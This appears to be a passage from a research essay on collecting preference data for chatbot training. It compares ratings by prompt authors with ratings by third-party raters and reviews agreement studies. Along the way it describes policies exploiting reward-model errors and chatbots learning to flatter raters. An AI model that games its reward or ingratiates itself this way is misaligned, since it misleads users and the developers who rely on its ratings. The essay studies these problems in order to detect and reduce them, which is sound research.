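This check can expose a leak but can't rule one out, because a better classifier might find clues that this one missed. It will also overlook small leaks. If the developer draws each rater at random from everyone except the author, even a perfect classifier is right only 5.3% of the time, and a test on 10,000 prompts could barely distinguish that from 5%. The best evidence that nothing leaks is a record showing that the developer drew raters without regard to the prompt.

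To test whether a leak affects what a model learns, the developer needs two copies of the same comparisons, one rated by each prompt's author and the other by someone drawn at random. Some artifacts will be visible before any training. In the example with Maya and Omar, short answers win 74% of the author-rated comparisons after "Hiya" and 50% of the reassigned ones. About 65 such comparisons in each copy would give an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% threshold. But when ten more people with no preference about length used the greeting, short answers won only 52% of the author-rated comparisons. Detecting that difference takes about 9,800 comparisons in each copy, so a small pilot study could easily miss it in a large pool.

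The developer can then train a reward model on each copy and test both by adding Maya's greeting to other people's prompts. Both models might shift towards short answers, since strangers may respond to the greeting too. An annotator artifact would therefore show up as a larger shift in the model trained on the authors' choices. Finding that this model predicts authors' choices better isn't enough to show an artifact, because authors also know things about their own requests that strangers don't.

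Testing on people who are absent from the training data helps locate the problem. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out whole groups of users, because shortcuts specific to a dataset can inflate a reward model's test scores. With reassigned comparisons, a developer can hold out authors and raters separately. If accuracy drops only for new raters, the model has fitted the preferences of the raters it was trained on, which assigning comparisons at random doesn't prevent. If accuracy drops for new authors whose prompts went to familiar raters, that suggests the model relies on who wrote the prompt, although the new authors may also ask harder questions. One held-out group can't show which explanation is right, as in Geva and colleagues' experiments, so the developer should repeat the test with many groups.

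The policy needs a separate test, because training can exploit errors in a reward model that ordinary comparisons don't reveal. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy to maximize the scores from one model and used the other to check its answers. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores than the other. A developer could split the data by rater instead. If the gap appeared sooner with author-rated comparisons than with reassigned ones, the policy would probably have learned to please particular people. The test should use the original training prompts, because ordinary benchmark prompts don't contain the habits that would trigger this behavior.

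## What is lost when someone else rates the answer

Maya asks a chatbot for a toast for her father's retirement party. One draft jokes about golf, and the other thanks him for his patience. Maya picks the second because she knows that her father has never played golf and hates being teased. A randomly drawn rater knows neither fact and may well prefer the joke. Having that rater choose instead stops Maya's writing habits from predicting the choice, but the choice also no longer reflects what she knew about her own request.

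How much is lost depends on how often third-party raters, who took no part in the conversation, would have made the same choice as the author. Several studies have collected judgments from both groups on the same material.

### Fact-checkers and voters

Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own prompts. To check the quality of these votes, Chiang and colleagues sampled 160 votes for each of two chatbot pairs and had two graduate students judge the same answers blind. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison.

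| Chatbots compared | Voter and first student | Voter and second student | The two students |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

For the first pair of chatbots, the students agreed with each other about 14 points more often than with the voters. For the second pair, the gap nearly disappeared, and one student agreed with the voters more often than with the other student. Chiang and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, and the disagreements between students mainly to prompts with no single right answer.

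If they are right, replacing the author with a careful stranger improves the ratings of factual answers. In both pairs, the students also chose GPT-4-Turbo, the stronger model, more often than the voters did, as one would expect if the students caught more errors. But the paper doesn't count how many disagreements came from errors, and a student checking facts could easily mistake an author's private reason for an oversight. A paid rater in a hurry would also catch fewer errors than these students did.

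### Authors who disagree with themselves

When another rater agrees with the author 75% of the time, less than a quarter of the author's judgments are lost, because authors don't always repeat their own choices. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them and the other didn't. Three days later, ten of these people repeated 75 comparisons and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

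A third-party rater can't match choices that the author makes partly at random, but the limit may be higher than 68%. Say that an author picks the answer she tends to prefer with probability q, independently each time. She then repeats her choice with probability

q² + (1 − q)²,

which is 0.68 when q is 0.8. A rater who always knew which answer she tended to prefer would match 80% of her choices. If she is instead certain about some comparisons and tosses a coin for the others, the best possible match is 68%. Any mixture of the two falls in between.

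The students' 73% to 83% agreement with Chatbot Arena's voters could therefore be close to the best anyone could do, if the voters were equally inconsistent. The voters were probably more consistent, at least when they compared GPT-4-Turbo with the much weaker Llama-2-13B, whereas in the memory study the same model wrote both answers.

### Satisfaction, liking and feeling

Judging whether someone is satisfied is harder than checking a fact. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2024), 51 users brought their own questions to a chat-based search service, where 25 other people acted as the search system. The users graded their satisfaction from 0 to 4. Three third-party raters then graded the conversations, trying to put themselves in the user's place.

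The median of the third-party raters' three grades matched the user's grade for only 33% of conversations. Much of the mismatch was between "satisfied" and "highly satisfied", and merging those two grades raised the match to 62%. For single replies it was 68%. Chu and colleagues also compared the raters' and users' views on which of two conversations the same user had liked better, and these agreed 71% to 79% of the time, depending on the method. This is close to the Chatbot Arena figures, but the two conversations were about different questions, rather than two answers to one prompt.

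When all three third-party raters gave a conversation the same merged grade, the user had also given that grade in 91% of cases. When one of the three dissented, the user agreed with the majority 68% of the time and with the dissenter 22% of the time. Agreement among third-party raters is therefore some evidence that they have correctly inferred the user's judgment.

Agreement among outside raters stops being good evidence that they understand the users once the raters have discussed their ratings. When Chu and colleagues had raters discuss their differences, the raters' agreement with each other rose from a kappa of 0.12 to 0.99, but their match with the users rose only from 62% to 63%. A developer who trains raters until they agree, and measures only that agreement, could mistake a shared reading for an understanding of the users.

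The gap is wider for conversations that people have for their own sake. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* describes DUO, a dataset of 314 dialogues between crowdworkers and chatbots. Half were about an emotional experience of the worker's own, and the rest were about an assigned topic, such as the piano. The workers rated how much they liked each dialogue and how closely the chatbot's style resembled theirs. Three third-party raters also judged 96 of the dialogues. The table shows how strongly each judgment correlated with the worker's liking for the dialogue, where 1 is a perfect positive correlation and 0 is none.

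| Judgment | Emotional experiences | Assigned topics |
|---|---|---|
| User: the chatbot's style resembled mine | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Third party: its style resembled the user's | −0.19 | 0.19 |
| Third party: liking for the dialogue | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Third party: the dialogue was consistent | 0.17 | 0.47 |

The figures of 0.75 and 0.67 probably overstate how much style matters to users, who answered both questions on one form right after the chat and may have marked everything high if they were in a good mood. Noise also lowers the third-party figures, since these raters agreed little with each other (an alpha below 0.25, on a scale like kappa's). Even so, the third-party raters' own liking predicted the user's poorly. On assigned topics, their best clue was the dialogue's consistency, which anyone can see from the transcript. They did worse on emotional experiences, perhaps because private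 matters are harder to judge from outside, but with about 50 dialogues of each kind, the difference between 0.14 and 0.35 could easily be chance.

A text can leave out much of what a rater needs to identify its author's emotions. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked which of 27 emotions each of their own posts expressed. Third-party raters who shared the author's age group, gender and race reached an average F1 of 0.32 against the author's labels, while raters who differed in at least two of these respects reached 0.28. Language models reached 0.40, mainly because they found more of the emotions that the authors had marked. Choosing from 27 emotions is much harder than choosing between two answers, so the low scores don't carry over to chatbot comparisons. But matching raters to authors by background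 helped only a little, so it probably wouldn't let a developer recover the author's view.

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) reports the sharpest contrast, though from the smallest sample. The paper studies how people informally test chatbots on their own tasks. In one part, six graduate students compared answers to coding prompts from the viewpoint of an invented user, such as a beginner. Pairs of students agreed on 94% of their overall choices for standard prompts and on 40% for prompts rewritten to include the invented user's circumstances and wishes. Students could also declare a tie, so guessing among the three options would have produced agreement about a third of the time.

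Only eight of the 32 items were personalized, the agreement rate varied widely between pairs of students, and the students admitted to skimming the longer answers. Itzhak and colleagues call the personalized result inconclusive. It also doesn't measure how much strangers' ratings differ from authors' ratings, because none of the students had written the prompts. It does suggest that strangers who must guess what another person wants may guess differently from one another.

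Little seems to be lost when third-party raters judge answers they can check, and they may judge these better than the request's author would. More is lost when the right choice depends on the author's circumstances or feelings. This pattern comes from comparing studies that measured different things, and no study has varied only how personal the request was.

Most prompts don't have one checkable answer. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to sort 3,580 prompts from five collections, most of them from Chatbot Arena. The model labeled 27% as closed-ended, 76% as open-ended and 19% as subjective, with some prompts in more than one group. Three models agreed that just over half of the prompts needed more context. But the best answer to an open-ended prompt doesn't always depend on who asked. A stranger who knows biology can judge an explanation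 of how antibiotics work, unless it has to suit a particular asker, such as a nurse or a ten-year-old.

### Knowledge or susceptibility

Reassignment is supposed to remove some of what authors add, so the disagreement in these figures is not necessarily a loss. In the ten-rater example, Theo rates flattering false answers far higher than the other nine raters do, so low agreement between him and the people who replace him means that reassignment is working as intended. An agreement rate doesn't distinguish between losing Maya's knowledge of her father and removing Theo's taste for flattery.

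Some Chatbot Arena voters overlooked factual errors, which supports this reply. The DUO results may support it too. If people like a chatbot more when it seems to talk as they do, a model could raise its ratings by mimicking them, and third-party raters would hardly reward the mimicry.

Other results point the opposite way, because authors are often harder to please than strangers. Chu and colleagues examined 33 conversations where the user's rating and the third-party raters' differed by at least two grades. The user was less satisfied in 29 of them. Eight of these users found a reply too short to be useful, three found one too long, and two complained that the replies came slowly, which a rater reading the transcript afterwards may not notice. Another eight gave no reason. However, people wrote the replies, not a model trained to earn high ratings, so the users may have met little flattery.

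Users in the memory study also preferred the plain answer more often than the personalized one. When the model was told to use personal information where appropriate, users preferred the personalized answer 39% of the time and the plain one 42%. When it was told to personalize as much as possible, the figures were 35% and 49%. AI judges picked the personalized answers much more often than the users did. If a developer had replaced these users with AI judges, the chatbot would have learned more of a habit that looks like ingratiation.

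A developer could separate authors' knowledge from their susceptibility to flattery by using pairs of answers that differ only in whether they praise the author. For example, one of two identical answers to Maya's request could have a sentence added praising her thoughtfulness. Her knowledge of her father can't help her choose between them, since the toast is the same in both. If authors choose the answer with praise more often than third-party raters do, the difference comes from being the person praised.

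A separate label for flattery would help with comparisons that a developer already has. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had three of their own team mark whether each of 299 replies contained "inappropriate agreement", then tested an AI grader against the majority. The grader flagged every reply that the majority had marked, but also 14% of the others. A developer could run such a grader on the comparisons where the author and a third-party rater disagree, and count how often each chose the flagged reply. However, the label would still depend on a stranger's judgment of what is inappropriate. A reply that approves of Maya's plan to leave out the jokes may look like flattery to someone who has never met her father.

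A third test is to give the outside rater the missing facts. If the rater switches to Maya's choice after learning that her father doesn't play golf, the disagreement came from a lack of knowledge. Any disagreement that remains could come from susceptibility, taste or inconsistency.

### A note for the rater

The same idea can be built into data collection. Before seeing any answers, the author writes a short note about what the answer is for. The note goes to the third-party rater but not to the policy.

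Malaviya and colleagues gave raters context for vague prompts, written as follow-up questions and answers. If someone asked whether coffee is healthy, for example, the context might include the question "Do you have hypertension?" and the answer "Yes." In one version of the experiment, only the raters saw this context, not the chatbots. Context raised agreement between human raters by about 3 to 5 points, and raters cited style less often as their reason.

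That is a modest gain, and it may not mean that raters choose more as an author would. Language models had written the context, so there was no real author whose choices the researchers could compare with the raters'. The raters also had to check both answers against each item of context before choosing, which would make them agree more with each other whether or not the items captured what anyone wanted. Chu and colleagues had already shown that, after discussion, raters can agree more with each other without agreeing more with the user.

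A note also has to state what the author wants from this particular answer, because general background helps the rater much less. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024), people read a profile of a survey respondent and guessed which of two options that person had chosen. The majority guess of three people was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and GPT-4 did no better. In the memory study, an AI judge that could read a user's stored personal details correctly predicted the user's clear preferences only 60% of the time.

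The note's main strength is that the author writes it before the answers exist, so it can convey much of what the author knows without conveying much of the author's weakness for praise. Maya can write that her father dislikes teasing. Theo is unlikely to ask for pleasant falsehoods. He'll write that he wants to know whether his business plan is sound, which gives a stranger good reason to mark down the flattering answer.

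But notes can also bring the annotator artifact back. Suppose Maya asks for a short answer in 80% of notes and Omar in 20%, the same rates at which they would have picked one, and the raters follow the notes. Short answers then win 74% of the comparisons after "Hiya", the same share as when the authors rated their own prompts. Hiding the notes from the policy doesn't prevent this, because the greeting predicts which length the author asked for.

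The developer could also include the note in the input to the policy and the reward model. Both would then receive the request for brevity directly, so the greeting would add no information about it. However, the chatbot would get less practice with the bare prompts that people type. It may be better to restrict notes to facts about the task, such as who the toast is for and what he dislikes, and leave length and tone to the rater. These facts change from one prompt to the next, so a habitual greeting does little to predict them.

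### Author ratings as a yardstick

Developers can also collect authors' ratings and keep them out of training. Search engines offer a precedent. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas and Craswell, 2023) describes gathering careful feedback from real searchers at Microsoft and using it to choose a language model, and instructions for it, that agreed with the searchers. The model then labeled search results in bulk. A chatbot developer could likewise test different instructions for third-party raters, choose the version that produces ratings closest to the authors' own, and train only on the third-party ratings.

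The authors' taste still has a small influence on the chatbot, since the developer acts on their ratings. Choosing one of 16 versions of a chatbot takes no more information than the answers to four yes-or-no questions, while 100,000 comparisons can supply up to 100,000 such answers. Four answers are too few to teach a model the separate tastes of 20 annotators, but they are enough to select the version that flatters everybody, if authors in general like being flattered. The developer therefore still needs an independent check on whether the chatbot's answers are true.

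Using authors' ratings this way requires both kinds of rating on at least a sample. If authors and third-party raters agree about 75% of the time, about 800 randomly chosen comparisons are enough to estimate the rate to within three percentage points either way. The developer needs that many for each kind of prompt, because an average over code and wedding speeches would hide how much agreement differs between them. Some authors should also judge the same answers twice, a few days apart, to measure their consistency. Where third-party raters agree with authors about as often as the authors' own consistency allows, almost nothing is lost by reassigning the rating. Where they agree much less often, the developer can add notes or adjust the third-party ratings to reflect what authors tend to want.

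*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives an example of how such an adjustment could work. Its reward model compares two answers on 12 features, including whether they make unwarranted assumptions about the user, and learns from users' choices how much to weight each one. On 291 clear preferences, it predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data 73% of the time, compared with 60% for the AI judge. Twelve weights can't store the tastes of 87 people, so the model can learn what authors generally want but not which author wants what. If the developer let the weights depend on the wording of the prompt, the model could learn individual authors' tastes. It would also learn any weakness that most authors share.
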